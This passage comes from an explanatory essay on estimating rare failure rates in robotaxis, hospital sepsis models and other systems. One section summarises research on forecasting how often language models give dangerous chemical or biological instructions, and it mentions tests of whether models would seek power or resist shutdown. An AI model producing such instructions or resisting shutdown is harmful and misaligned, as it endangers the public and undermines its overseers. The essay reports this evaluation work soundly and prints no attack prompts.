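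The clearest gap is in deaths, which Waymo counts together with serious injuries and doesn't compare separately. Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* found one death in the federal crash reports on Waymo for the year to May 2026. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and was hit by another car, whose driver fled. Waymo's car may well have done nothing wrong, but the benchmark also counts crashes regardless of fault. Even if this were the only fatal crash in the 271 million miles, the 95% upper bound would be about 1.7 per 100 million miles, which is above RAND's national figure for human drivers. That figure includes freeways and rural roads, so it isn't a fair standard for city driving anyway. Waymo's death rate may be far below the human rate, but its cars haven't yet driven enough miles to show it. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor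 de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that the total grew by 50 million miles since the previous report, which covered the period to March. At that pace, 8.8 billion miles would take more than 40 years, though the fleet is growing.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, supports the general picture. It covered about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The researchers first estimated which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police, and only 22% of 736 reported crashes involving automated vehicles qualified. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that Waymo's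 rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and, on a small sample, 4% higher in Austin.

According to Infobae, the president of IIHS warned that current data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. Infobae also cites Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, who argues that aggregate figures can serve as publicity and play down edge cases and traffic jams. The criticism has some force. The human benchmark leaves out freeways, so the comparison helps little in judging the construction-zone failures that led to a recall in 2026. The 271 million miles also mix many software versions, so they show Waymo's average past performance, and a fault in last week's release would barely affect them. Waymo treats the record as a check after deployment and uses a separate process to decide whether a new release is safe enough.

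### Demands of a kind never tested

Waymo notes that its cities get no appreciable snow, so neither its crash data nor the human benchmark covers driving in snow. More miles in the same cities would not provide that data.

A short calculation shows how much this matters. Let q be the share of future demands that belong to a kind the test could not have included. On the remaining share, 1 − q, the system has passed n clean demands, so its failure rate there is at most about 3/n. On the new kind there is no evidence, so the cautious assumption is again that the system always fails. The bound on the overall probability of failure is then about

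(1 − q) × 3/n + q

With 30,000 clean trips and one future trip in 1,000 of a new kind, the bound is 0.999 × 0.0001 + 0.001, or about 0.0011, which is eleven times the agreed limit. Ten times as many clean trips would lower the bound to 0.00101, but further testing on the old profile could never bring it below 0.001.

The quantity q covers only conditions that the test excluded, such as snow when the test took place in a city where it never snows, and conditions that appeared only after the test ended. It doesn't include kinds of demand that the test could have drawn but happened to miss. If a situation arises once in 100,000 trips, both in the test and in use, the term 3/n already allows for it.

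Assuming that the system always fails on the new kind is pessimistic, since a car that has never driven in snow will probably complete some trips in it. But the assessor cannot justify a lower figure from the clean record, so other evidence is needed. If the company made 60 trips in snow without a failure, the failure rate in snow would be below about 5%, and the bound in the example would fall from 0.0011 to about 0.00015. The confidence would drop to about 90%, because either of the two limits could be wrong. Those 60 trips would lower the bound more than millions of extra trips on dry roads. Alternatively, the company could keep the cars off the road when it snows, or send out only a few of them at first.

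All of this requires someone to know that snow is missing and to estimate how common it will be. Daniels and Tudor give an example in which nobody knows what is missing. A program that mishandles 29 February starts running on 1 March 2016 and completes 35,040 hours without a failure by the end of 28 February 2020. Littlewood and Strigini's formula then gives it a 99.93% chance of surviving the next day, when it is certain to fail. An assessor who had thought of leap years would have set q at 24 hours in 35,064, or about 0.0007, and obtained a bound about nine times 3/n.

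### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

The developer of a language model may test it on a few thousand queries before it has to answer billions. If none of 1,000 test queries produces dangerous instructions, the rule of three gives an upper limit of three in 1,000 on the failure rate, which is too high to be useful at that scale. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to get more information from each query by measuring its "elicitation probability", the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A model's answers vary, so a query that gets a refusal on one attempt may get the dangerous answer on another. Two queries that have produced only refusals may differ in this probability by a factor of a thousand.

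Their forecast relies on extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and take the ten highest scores in the test. They plot each of these scores on the horizontal axis and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high on the vertical axis. Under fairly general conditions the points should lie close to a straight line, and the researchers extend that line to predict the score of the riskiest query in a much larger set.

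As an example with invented numbers, suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The exponent has shrunk to two-thirds of its size, and because the line is straight, it shrinks by the same factor with every further tenfold increase in the number of queries. The riskiest query in 10,000 would then have a chance of about one in 460, and the riskiest in 100,000 about one in 60.

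Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. Another model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these and checked them against the results for up to 90,000 others. The forecast for the riskiest query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. This rose to 86% when they used 900 queries to predict the result for 90,000. Some misses were large, and the average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk, which is the more dangerous mistake, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

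Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which the researchers could calculate without generating thousands of answers. In a smaller, more realistic experiment, they sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword that marked useful instructions. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would succeed in more than half of attempts. The researchers also tried the method on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist being shut down, and it again did better than the simpler method. But a model's choice between two written options may not reliably predict what it would do in an open-ended task.

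The method has the same weakness as the rule of three. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, which was true by construction in their experiments. They say they did not study distribution shift, and they expect that attackers may adapt to the model and that users may put it to new uses. A new style of attack is a new kind of demand, and a line fitted to old attacks gives no information about it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a more efficient way to estimate the risk of each query and also forecasts the worst risk on unseen ones. Its test and deployment queries came from a single collection of 7,725, made up of 309 originals with 25 paraphrases each, so it did not test forecasts under distribution shift either. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure elicitation probabilities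 on real queries after release. This would help with gradual changes, but the developer would learn about an entirely new attack only after people had begun to use it.

### The dispute over numbers for design faults

Some engineers think calculations like these should not be applied to software. The guidance for airborne software, DO-178C, offers no method for predicting software reliability, on the grounds that the available methods didn't give trustworthy results. But IEC 61508 accepts statistical testing. Daniels and Tudor side with DO-178C, arguing that methods built for hardware that wears out don't carry over to design faults.

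Their best examples are counterexamples to the assumption that every demand has the same chance of failure. Suppose a program counts its own runs and gives a wrong output when the counter returns to zero after 65,535. The program will work 65,535 times in a row and then fail. Just before that failure, the rule of three would have put the probability of failure below about one in 22,000, even though the next run was certain to fail. They also observe that running a million copies for an hour each is no evidence that any copy will run for two hours.

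These examples show that a tester can choose the wrong unit of exposure or miss a relevant condition, but they aren't evidence against using probability. If the tester treats everything from one restart to the next as a single demand, the counter becomes an ordinary fault that a long enough demand will reveal. Even when a fault is fully deterministic, the people responsible for the program may not know when its trigger will arrive, and the probability describes that uncertainty.

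Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, had already answered an earlier version of this argument. They disagreed with two groups, one of which wanted better engineering practices and no numbers. Littlewood and Strigini replied that anyone who prefers one set of practices to another must believe that the preferred set leads to fewer accidents, which is a claim about frequency. The evidence for such claims was poor. For instance, nobody was collecting data on how often a property that engineers had "proved" about a program later turned out to be false.

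The other group had cited Littlewood and Strigini's own 1993 paper to defend the aviation rules. They reasoned that if nobody can demonstrate a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours, it must be right to certify software without such a demonstration. Littlewood and Strigini rejected this as well, arguing that if the evidence supports only limited confidence in a flight control system, the people deciding whether to use it should be told so. Those people can then refuse the system, or openly accept a weaker requirement as a judgement about tolerable risk.

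They also said that the limit to what testing can show depends on the system, the evidence and the budget, and denied having fixed it at one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, as others had claimed. Cheaper computing had already moved the limit by letting engineers run enormous numbers of simulated tests. The main constraint then becomes doubt about whether the simulator is realistic and whether it detects failures. Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles by 2020, according to Zhao and colleagues. That is more than the 8.8 billion needed to estimate a death rate to within 20%, but nobody would accept simulated miles as a measurement of deaths on real roads.

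They said that if they rewrote the 1993 paper, they would put more weight on the assessor's confidence in a claim, as distinct from the failure rate claimed. For example, good development practice is evidence that a program may have no faults at all, but it doesn't support any particular failure rate above zero.

Littlewood and Strigini seem to have the stronger argument, and it is stronger still for learned systems, which have no complete specification to check against. Zhao and colleagues note that nobody can yet prove the design correct for a car that learned to drive from examples, so the case for its reliability has to rely more on its performance in operation.

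## Reusing evidence when conditions change

When a company moves its robotaxis to a new city, it brings a test record from the old one. The simplest options are to count the whole record or none of it. Suppose the cars have made 10,000 trips without a failure in a city where one trip in 1,000 crosses a tram line. They handle everything else perfectly but fail at one tram crossing in 20. Only about ten of the old trips included a crossing, so the cars had a 60% chance of a clean record, and the rule of three then puts their failure rate below 0.03%. In the new city, 5% of trips cross a tram line. The true failure rate there is 0.25%, about eight times the bound that the company would be quoting. (All the numbers are invented.)

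Discarding the record avoids this error, but the company would have to collect evidence again for the 95% of trips in the new city that are of a kind its cars have already made thousands of times. Discarding isn't always cautious either, since a company with a bad record could clear it by moving. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) criticise both practices in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*. They note that several regulatory principles, such as "substantial equivalence" for medical devices in the US, require a changed product to be no worse than the old one, but don't specify how much weight that judgement should have relative to new test results.

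### Reweighting old tests

A middle course is to count each old test in proportion to how much more common its condition is in the new setting. The weight of a test is

w = share of the condition in new use / share of the condition in the old tests

A trip with a tram crossing gets a weight of 0.05/0.001 = 50, and any other trip gets 0.95/0.999, or about 0.95. To estimate the new failure rate, the assessor adds up the weights of the failed trips and divides by 10,000. If the only failure had been on one of the ten trips with a crossing, the old rate would be 0.01% and the reweighted rate 50/10,000, or 0.5%. This equals the new share of trips with a crossing (5%) multiplied by the observed failure rate on those trips (one in ten).

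The estimate becomes less precise, because ten trips now have to stand in for 500. The usual measure of the loss is the effective sample size, which Kish introduced in 1965, according to *Reconstructing and resampling* (2025), a guide for gravitational-wave astronomers. It is meant to give the number of tests drawn directly from the new conditions that would give an equally precise estimate:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

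Here the sum of the weights is 10,000 and the sum of their squares is about 34,000, so the 10,000 old trips provide about as much evidence as 2,900 new ones.

The figure of 2,900 is too generous for this purpose. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) shows that the formula rests on several doubtful approximations. As one consequence, the result depends only on the weights and not on the quantity being estimated, although the same weighted tests can estimate one quantity well and another very badly. If none of the 10,000 trips failed, applying the rule of three to 2,900 trips would give a failure rate below about 0.1%. But ten crossings without a failure only show that the failure rate at crossings is below about 26%. Since 5% of trips in the new city include a crossing, failures there could still affect up to 1.3% of all trips. The old record therefore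 provides roughly as much evidence about trams as 200 trips in the new city, which would also include about ten crossings.

The method fails if the old data contain no crossings, which would happen by chance 37% of the time in a record of 1,000 trips. No trip is then multiplied by 50, and all the trips have equal weights. The formula therefore gives an effective sample size of 1,000, the highest possible, for a record with no evidence about 5% of future demands. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) offers a diagnostic that warns when a few very large weights make the effective sample size unreliable, but it can't detect a missing condition, which produces no large weight. The assessor has to treat that 5% as untested, and by the earlier bound for untested demands, no amount of old data can then bring the limit on the failure rate below 5%.

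Reweighting also assumes that a tram crossing in the new city is as difficult as one in the old city. If the new trams run faster or the signals look different, the calculation uses a failure rate that no longer applies. The assessor could define narrower conditions, such as crossings with fast trams, but this runs into the reference class problem again, because each condition would contain fewer trips from the old city.

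### Conservative Bayesian inference

Reweighting uses only the test results, not what the assessor knew beforehand. Bayesian inference can include both, but it normally requires a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before the test. Zhao and colleagues argue that hardly anyone can justify so much detail, and that when the data contain few or no failures, the invented details largely determine the result. In their conservative version, the assessor states only a few beliefs. The method then considers every prior consistent with those beliefs and reports the least favourable posterior, which is the assessor's probability updated with the test results.

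The simplest case has one environment and one belief. The assessor is confident to degree θ that the failure rate is no higher than some very low goal ε, and wants to claim that it is no higher than a looser limit p. A sceptic who accepts this belief can still arrange the probabilities as unhelpfully as possible. The sceptic puts all of θ exactly at ε, because among the good systems that one is the least likely to produce a clean record. The remaining 1 − θ goes just above p, because those are the bad systems most likely to produce a clean record by luck. After n demands without a failure, the confidence in the claim is

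θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Zhao and colleagues apply this to RAND's question about road deaths. They suppose that the developer aims for a death rate one hundredth that of human drivers. An assessor who is 90% confident before the test that the developer has met this goal needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers, compared with RAND's 275 million. An assessor who starts with 10% confidence needs 476 million. Neither assessor can support a claim stricter than the goal, however far the cars drive, because their initial belief gives no reason to think the cars are any safer than that.

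Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues extend the method to a vehicle that has driven in a city in winter and will now drive there in summer with the same software. The assessor wants to support the claim that the summer failure rate is at most one in 1,000. Exposure is measured in scenarios, which are short sequences of traffic events. In their example, adverse conditions make up 14% of winter scenarios and 9% of summer ones, so the assessor is 90% confident that the failure rate is no higher in summer than in winter. The assessor is also 80% confident, for each season, that the failure rate is at most one in 10,000.

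Each candidate prior now gives a probability to every pair of failure rates, *x* for winter and *y* for summer. Given such a pair, the chance of a clean record over *a* winter scenarios and *b* summer scenarios is (1 − *x*)ᵃ(1 − *y*)ᵇ. The assessor multiplies each pair's prior probability by this chance, rescales the results to add up to one, and sums those with *y* within the limit. The method searches all priors that fit the three beliefs for the one that makes this sum smallest.

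Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report that, with 200 clean summer scenarios, the confidence rises from 0.844 with no winter evidence to about 0.899 with 1,000 clean winter scenarios. They calculate that those 1,000 old winter scenarios replace about 120 new summer ones, or about eight old scenarios for each new one. The gain levels off as the winter record grows.

These are the researchers' own figures, and their short paper omits the proof. The beliefs as stated seem to allow a less favourable prior:

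| Prior probability | Winter failure rate | Summer failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1 | Fails every time | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1 | Just above 1 in 1,000 | The same as in winter |
| 0.1 | Never fails | Just above 1 in 1,000 |

Adding up the rows confirms that this prior satisfies all three beliefs. It gives a confidence of 0.827 without the winter record and 0.847 with it, so 0.899 doesn't appear to be the worst case. The main lesson still holds, since by this calculation the winter record raises confidence as much as about 160 extra summer scenarios would. But anyone who wants to present such a number to a regulator should see the proof first.

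### Testing the belief that conditions are no worse

This argument depends mostly on the 90% confidence that summer is no worse than winter. With the numbers above, an assessor who was certain of this would reach a worst-case confidence of 0.922. At 90% the figure is 0.847, and at 80% it is 0.765, which is lower than the 0.827 the assessor would get by ignoring the winter record.

Zhao and colleagues found the same sensitivity in their earlier example, in which a car moves from City A to City B after 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that City B is no worse, the car needs no further miles to support the claim there. With 1% doubt, it needs about 19 million more miles. If the assessor is only 80% confident, it needs about 170 million, more than twice what City A required. The researchers explain that the assessor strongly believed the developer had met its goal in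 City A, but for City B has only the weaker belief that it is no worse than City A. They advise comparing the result with an assessment from scratch. If the assessor holds both beliefs with only 50% confidence, the worst-case confidence is zero no matter how long the test is, because the cases in which City A is safe might be exactly those in which City B is worse.

A very long old record can even reduce confidence in the new setting. In the winter example, with the prior in the table, 10,000 clean winter scenarios would lower the confidence to about 0.755. A record that long is more likely from a car that never fails in winter than from one that fails once in 10,000 scenarios, and in the table the car that never fails in winter is unsafe in summer. Zhao and colleagues call their version of this effect "too good to be true". It is a warning that the prior allows for a serious difference between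 the two settings.

An unforeseen situation can make the belief false without changing the data behind it. The fall in adverse scenarios from 14% to 9% covers only conditions that somebody listed as adverse. If the car fails in one in 1,000 adverse scenarios and one in 100,000 others, its failure rate is about 15 in 100,000 in winter and 10 in 100,000 in summer, so summer is safer. But if something nobody listed, such as street markets that close half the road, affects one summer scenario in 1,000 and makes the car fail one time in ten, the summer rate doubles to about 20 in 100,000. Summer is then worse than winter, although the weather and traffic statistics are the same.

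The method uses conservative assumptions for everything the assessor leaves open, but it takes the stated beliefs as given. The assessor should therefore report the result for several levels of confidence that the new setting is no worse, including levels at which the old record no longer helps. It would also help to ask people who know the new setting what happens there that doesn't happen in the old one. Zhao and colleagues apply the same mathematics to a software update, although a fix may introduce new faults.

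### Records that leave out the type of failure

Old records often contain less detail than a new assessment needs. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor that watches a driverless car's plans and either allows them or intervenes. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. A company may have logged that the monitor failed without logging which kind of failure it was.

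Conservative Bayesian inference, which already uses the worst prior, covers this gap if the record contains no failures. Salako and Muhammad found that, in that case, an assessor needs the same number of failure-free decisions for 95% confidence whether or not the assessor distinguishes the two types.

After one failure, a log that omits the type of failure can leave an assessor too confident in the system. In an invented example, an assessor is 90% confident that a monitor is good. A good monitor fails once in a million decisions, almost always with a false alarm, and misses a danger only once in a billion. A bad monitor fails once in 10,000 decisions, and half of its failures are missed dangers. The monitor makes 10,000 decisions and fails once. If the log records only "one failure", the assessor's confidence that the monitor is good falls to about 20%. If the log records a missed danger,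 that confidence falls to about one in 2,000, because good monitors hardly ever miss dangers.

In Salako and Muhammad's calculations, the monitor makes about 900 billion decisions without failing, enough for 95% confidence in a very low failure rate, and then fails once. Regaining that confidence takes about ten trillion more decisions without a failure if the type of failure is recorded, and about a thousandth as many if the calculation ignores type. The larger figure assumes that neither type of failure can be rarer than one in 10¹⁵ decisions. If the assessor can't rule out that good monitors never fail in one of the two ways, a single failure reduces the worst-case confidence to zero, and no later record can restore it.

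If a log doesn't record the type of each failure, an assessor can still use it safely by calculating the worst-case confidence for every possible division of the failures into types and taking the lowest. For two failures, the possibilities are two false alarms, two missed dangers, or one of each. The resulting confidence may be discouragingly low, but the missing detail can't make it too optimistic.

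The same researchers also examined the assumption that successive decisions are independent. If an assessor doubts this assumption, a growing clean record at first raises the worst-case confidence and then lowers it, eventually to zero, because the good run may reflect a long stretch of easy conditions. This matters for any record from a single season or route. Salako and Muhammad add that their results hold only between changes of environment and significant software updates, so an assessor moving a system to a new setting would have to combine them with a method like the one for winter and summer.

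### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals have made the mistake of full reuse on a large scale. In 2018, Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Early treatment saves lives. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic developed and validated the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals then adopted it, though outsiders had published little about its accuracy.

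Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. According to the review *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, the model had an AUC of 0.63, caught 33% of sepsis cases, and was right in 12% of its alerts. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. In 1,000 hospitalisations, the model would have flagged about 190 patients, including 23 of the 70 with sepsis, and missed the other 47. MedCity News (2021) described its accuracy as "substantially worse" than Epic had claimed.

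Part of the gap came from a disagreement about what the model was meant to predict. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but considered its definition of sepsis, which was based on billing codes, imprecise and not clinically meaningful. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports Epic's reply that a higher alert threshold would suit doctors and nurses better. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but the model would also catch fewer than a third of the cases. The AUC would stay the same because it covers all thresholds.

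*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that later evaluations of the model at other sites gave AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. Testing at a single site could therefore have suggested that the model performed reasonably well or that it performed worse than chance. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that several of Epic's prediction models also performed worse and varied more in outside studies than in the company's own figures.

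Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can tune on data from its own past patients. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* notes that this version was trained using a clinical definition of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had tuned it first. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, while the old version's ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 at the same sites. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86 for the new version, so this time the company's figures were reasonably accurate. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 health care organisations still had the original.

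The new results still don't transfer well from one hospital to another. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to send an alert at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia had to send one at 37. If Michigan used Emory's threshold, it would miss many more cases. The proportion of flagged patients who had sepsis also varied, from 13% to 26%.

The published figures allow a rough test of reweighting. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, 1.8% of the encounters analysed involved sepsis, and 20% of the patients flagged at the 60% threshold had it. At Oregon Health & Science University, 6.4% of encounters involved sepsis. Reweighting MetroHealth's results for this difference alone predicts that about half of the patients flagged in Oregon would have sepsis. The actual share was 26%, because patients without sepsis were flagged about three times as often there as in Cleveland. The two hospitals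 had tuned their copies separately, so this isn't a pure test, but it shows that correcting for one known difference can still leave a large error.

Wong and colleagues suggest that Oregon and Michigan did worse because they are specialist centres, whose patients have more complicated illnesses and more often develop sepsis after admission. The study counted only sepsis that doctors eventually tested for and treated, and the alerts may have influenced which patients those were. Despite these weaknesses, its advice that each hospital check the model on its own patients seems right. A hospital with thousands of patients can do this for a common condition, but a robotaxi company can't do it for deaths, because they are too rare.

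### What prediction guarantees promise

Researchers have also looked for guarantees that still hold when conditions change. Much of this work concerns conformal prediction, a way of attaching a valid margin of error to any model's predictions. The system gives a range or a set of answers instead of a single one. To decide how wide to make it, the developer measures how far off the model was in past cases with known outcomes, and finds the error that about 95% of them stayed within. The system then includes every answer within that distance of its prediction. If the new case comes from the same source as the old ones, the set will contain the truth at least 95% of the time, even if the model is poor, though a poor model gives wider sets.

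The guarantee weakens when the source changes. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves that a guarantee of 1 − α falls to 1 − α − ρ, where ρ is the total variation distance between the old and new conditions, meaning the largest difference in any one event's probability between the two. When tram crossings rise from 0.1% to 5% of trips and nothing else changes, ρ is 0.049, so a 95% guarantee becomes about 90%. That may be good enough for a model that suggests delivery times. But a 99.99% guarantee falls to about 95%, which is too weak to show that a robotaxi fails on fewer than one trip in 10,000.

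Weighting the old cases can restore the full guarantee. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) explains that this works if the developer knows how much more common each input has become and the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. Reweighting test results has the same requirements, and the hospitals in Cleveland and Oregon apparently didn't meet the second. In practice, the developer has to estimate the weights from data.

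Others try to do without outcomes from the new setting. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) uses the model's own guesses as provisional labels and derives a lower limit on how often the prediction sets will contain the truth. The limit holds only if the shift is bounded. In the paper's image-recognition experiments, the sets that contained the truth more reliably were also larger, which makes them less informative.

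For language models, *C-GRPO* (2026) gives a bound that weakens steadily as the shift grows, until the case far from the original data is "completely uncontrolled". The researchers calibrated a small model on school mathematics problems and then tested it on less similar material, up to graduate-level science questions. In every test, the sets contained the truth at well above the guaranteed rate. This is encouraging, but the guaranteed rate falls as the material becomes less similar, so exceeding it is less impressive.

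A system can also invalidate its own guarantee. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studies groups of controllers that adjust their safety margins to measured errors. The new margins change how the controllers behave, so their errors differ from those used to set the margins. The paper adds an allowance for this shift, which is possible because the designers know it is coming.

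Even when it holds in full, the basic guarantee is an average over all cases. If 5% of trips cross a tram line, a system could be wrong on all of those trips, right on the rest, and still meet a 95% guarantee. None of these methods can determine ρ for a change nobody has observed. Unlabelled data from the new city is fairly cheap to collect and would usefully show that trams are more common there, but the developer would also need outcomes to learn whether the cars can handle trams.

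## Testing outside the expected conditions

A company that wants to know how its cars handle trams can send the cars to tram crossings, or simulate thousands of crossings with faster trams and worse light. Such tests are a good way to discover that the cars can fail, but they seldom show how often passengers will experience the failure. Estimating that frequency requires a different kind of test.

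### Finding failures and estimating their frequency

Suppose a tester uses a search program that adjusts each simulated crossing based on the last result, to make a collision more likely. After 500 crossings, the car has hit a tram 60 times. That 12% depends on the search as much as on the car, since a more effective program would have made the same car crash more often. Engineers can use the 60 collisions to find and repair faults, but they can't calculate a failure rate from them because nobody knows how likely the program was to pick each crossing.

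If testers know the sampling rule, they can estimate how often failures would occur in real use. In the company's profile, a million random trips include about 1,000 during signal outages, with about 10 failures. A tester who simulates only outages, drawn at random from those that real trips would meet, can see about 10 failures in 1,000 runs, a thousandth as many as random trips would require. The tester weights each failure by 0.001, the share of trips that meet an outage, using the same kind of weight as for reused tests. Outages therefore contribute about 10 failures per million trips. Statisticians call this importance sampling. The estimate is wrong if outages are more common than the profile assumes, or if the tester picks the busiest junctions instead of sampling at random.

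Searching for hard cases doesn't always make a system safer than random testing does, either. In their 2025 paper on testing driverless cars with chosen scenarios, Zhao and colleagues adapt an older model of software testing to show why. A car has one fault, which causes failures in a share q of random scenarios. If a test hits the fault, the developers repair it completely and add no new one. After t random scenarios, the fault has escaped with probability (1 − q)ᵗ, so the expected failure rate is

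q(1 − q)ᵗ

In a directed test, the tester divides the scenarios into classes and runs tᵢ tests in class i, each with a chance dᵢ of hitting the fault. The expected failure rate is then

q · Π(1 − dᵢ)^tᵢ

where Π means multiplying over all classes. Some invented numbers show the difference. The tester can afford 10,000 tests and spreads them evenly over 100 classes. The fault affects one scenario in 100 within a single class and none elsewhere.

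| Share of that class in use | Failures per million scenarios before testing | Expected after random tests | Expected after directed tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 9.0 | 3.7 |
| 20% | 2,000 | Practically none | 730 |

Suppose a fault affects one class of situation, and directed testing divides its tests equally among 100 listed classes. Directed testing is better than random testing at finding the fault when the class is rare, because random tests hardly ever reach it. It is much worse when the class is common, because 99 of every 100 directed tests go to other classes. The two methods are equally effective when the class makes up 1% of use, which is one divided by the number of classes. If nobody has listed the class, directed testing misses the fault, but random testing on real roads can still find it.

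### When to stop, and what risk remains

Zhao and colleagues argue that testers who use chosen scenarios have no sound rule for stopping and no estimate of the risk that remains when they stop. Testers usually rely on coverage instead. They list conditions, divide each into ranges, and stop after running at least one test in every combination of ranges.

The coverage figure can depend on how the tester chooses the ranges. The flooded road in the Waymo incident had a speed limit of 40 mph. If a tester had divided roads into those with limits up to 45 mph and those above, a single flood test on a 25 mph street would have counted as covering "flooded, slower road". The report would have shown 100% coverage without any test on a road like the one where the car drove on. Even with sensible ranges, coverage does not give the probability of failure.

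They propose instead that the tester stop when the estimated probability of failure in a random scenario is below the accepted limit. The estimate is the same weighted sum that the company and the city used for their robotaxis. Working class by class also helps the tester divide the budget. For example, after 300 outage tests without a failure, the tester can put the failure rate in outages below about 1%. If outages affect 0.1% of trips, they add at most about one failure in 100,000 trips, a tenth of the agreed limit, so the tester could reasonably move on to rain. But the rule depends on the list of classes and their shares. The researchers describe their models as a proof of concept and leave open how to update the shares as roads change.

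### Ways to make a test unfamiliar

The simplest method is to perturb inputs that the system already handles, for instance by adding fog to a photograph or rewording a question. The tester knows the right answer in advance, provided that the change preserves the meaning, which is easy to get wrong. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline customer with three checked bags. In one supposedly equivalent rewording, the customer is bringing "a few bags with me", three in total, so an agent could reasonably book no checked luggage. Perturbed inputs also stay close to familiar ones, so a system could handle every foggy version of a known junction and still fail at an unfamiliar kind of junction.

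Testers can also inject faults, such as a dead sensor or a web service that doesn't respond. This tests the recovery code, which normal operation rarely uses. But an injector produces only the faults that somebody wrote into it, and most injectors produce each fault independently of the others. Real faults often occur together. A power cut knocks out hundreds of traffic lights at once and may also disable the mobile network that a stranded car uses to call for help.

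Testing combinations of hazards reveals failures that no single condition causes. A simulator can run every pair of listed conditions many times overnight, but it is itself a source of error. Zhao and colleagues describe an example in which a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The tester wants to be 95% confident that the two estimates differ by less than two percentage points, but the results give only 83% confidence. Doubling the simulated runs raises this to 91%. The developers then improve the simulator, and a new set of 2,000 runs has 58 near misses, which is just enough to meet the 95% target. The tester uses a final 50,000 runs to estimate that the near-miss rate is between 2.7% and 3.0%.

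That range describes the simulator. The 17 near misses on the road are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1.8% to 5.0%, and more simulation can't narrow this. The tolerance of two percentage points is 200 times the robotaxi company's limit of one failure in 10,000. The researchers acknowledge that when failures are rare, a small road sample will usually contain none, so a tester also needs evidence that the simulator's physics is right. They add that the road and the simulator can have the same failure rate but quite different failures. This is the main worry for combined hazards, since a simulator may model water and speed well separately but get their interaction wrong.

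Developers can imitate the unforeseen more directly by withholding a whole category of data from training. A developer with data on ten kinds of road condition trains ten versions of the system, each without one kind, and tests each version on the kind it never saw. Thousands of test runs can make the result look more reliable than it is, because the sample is only ten categories. Even if all ten versions cope, the system could still fail on up to 26% of new categories, at 95% confidence. This bound assumes that future surprises resemble the withheld categories, which are all things that people had thought of. The versions tested also differ from the one released, which is trained on all ten categories. If a language model was trained on much of the internet, its developer can seldom be sure that a category was missing from the training data.

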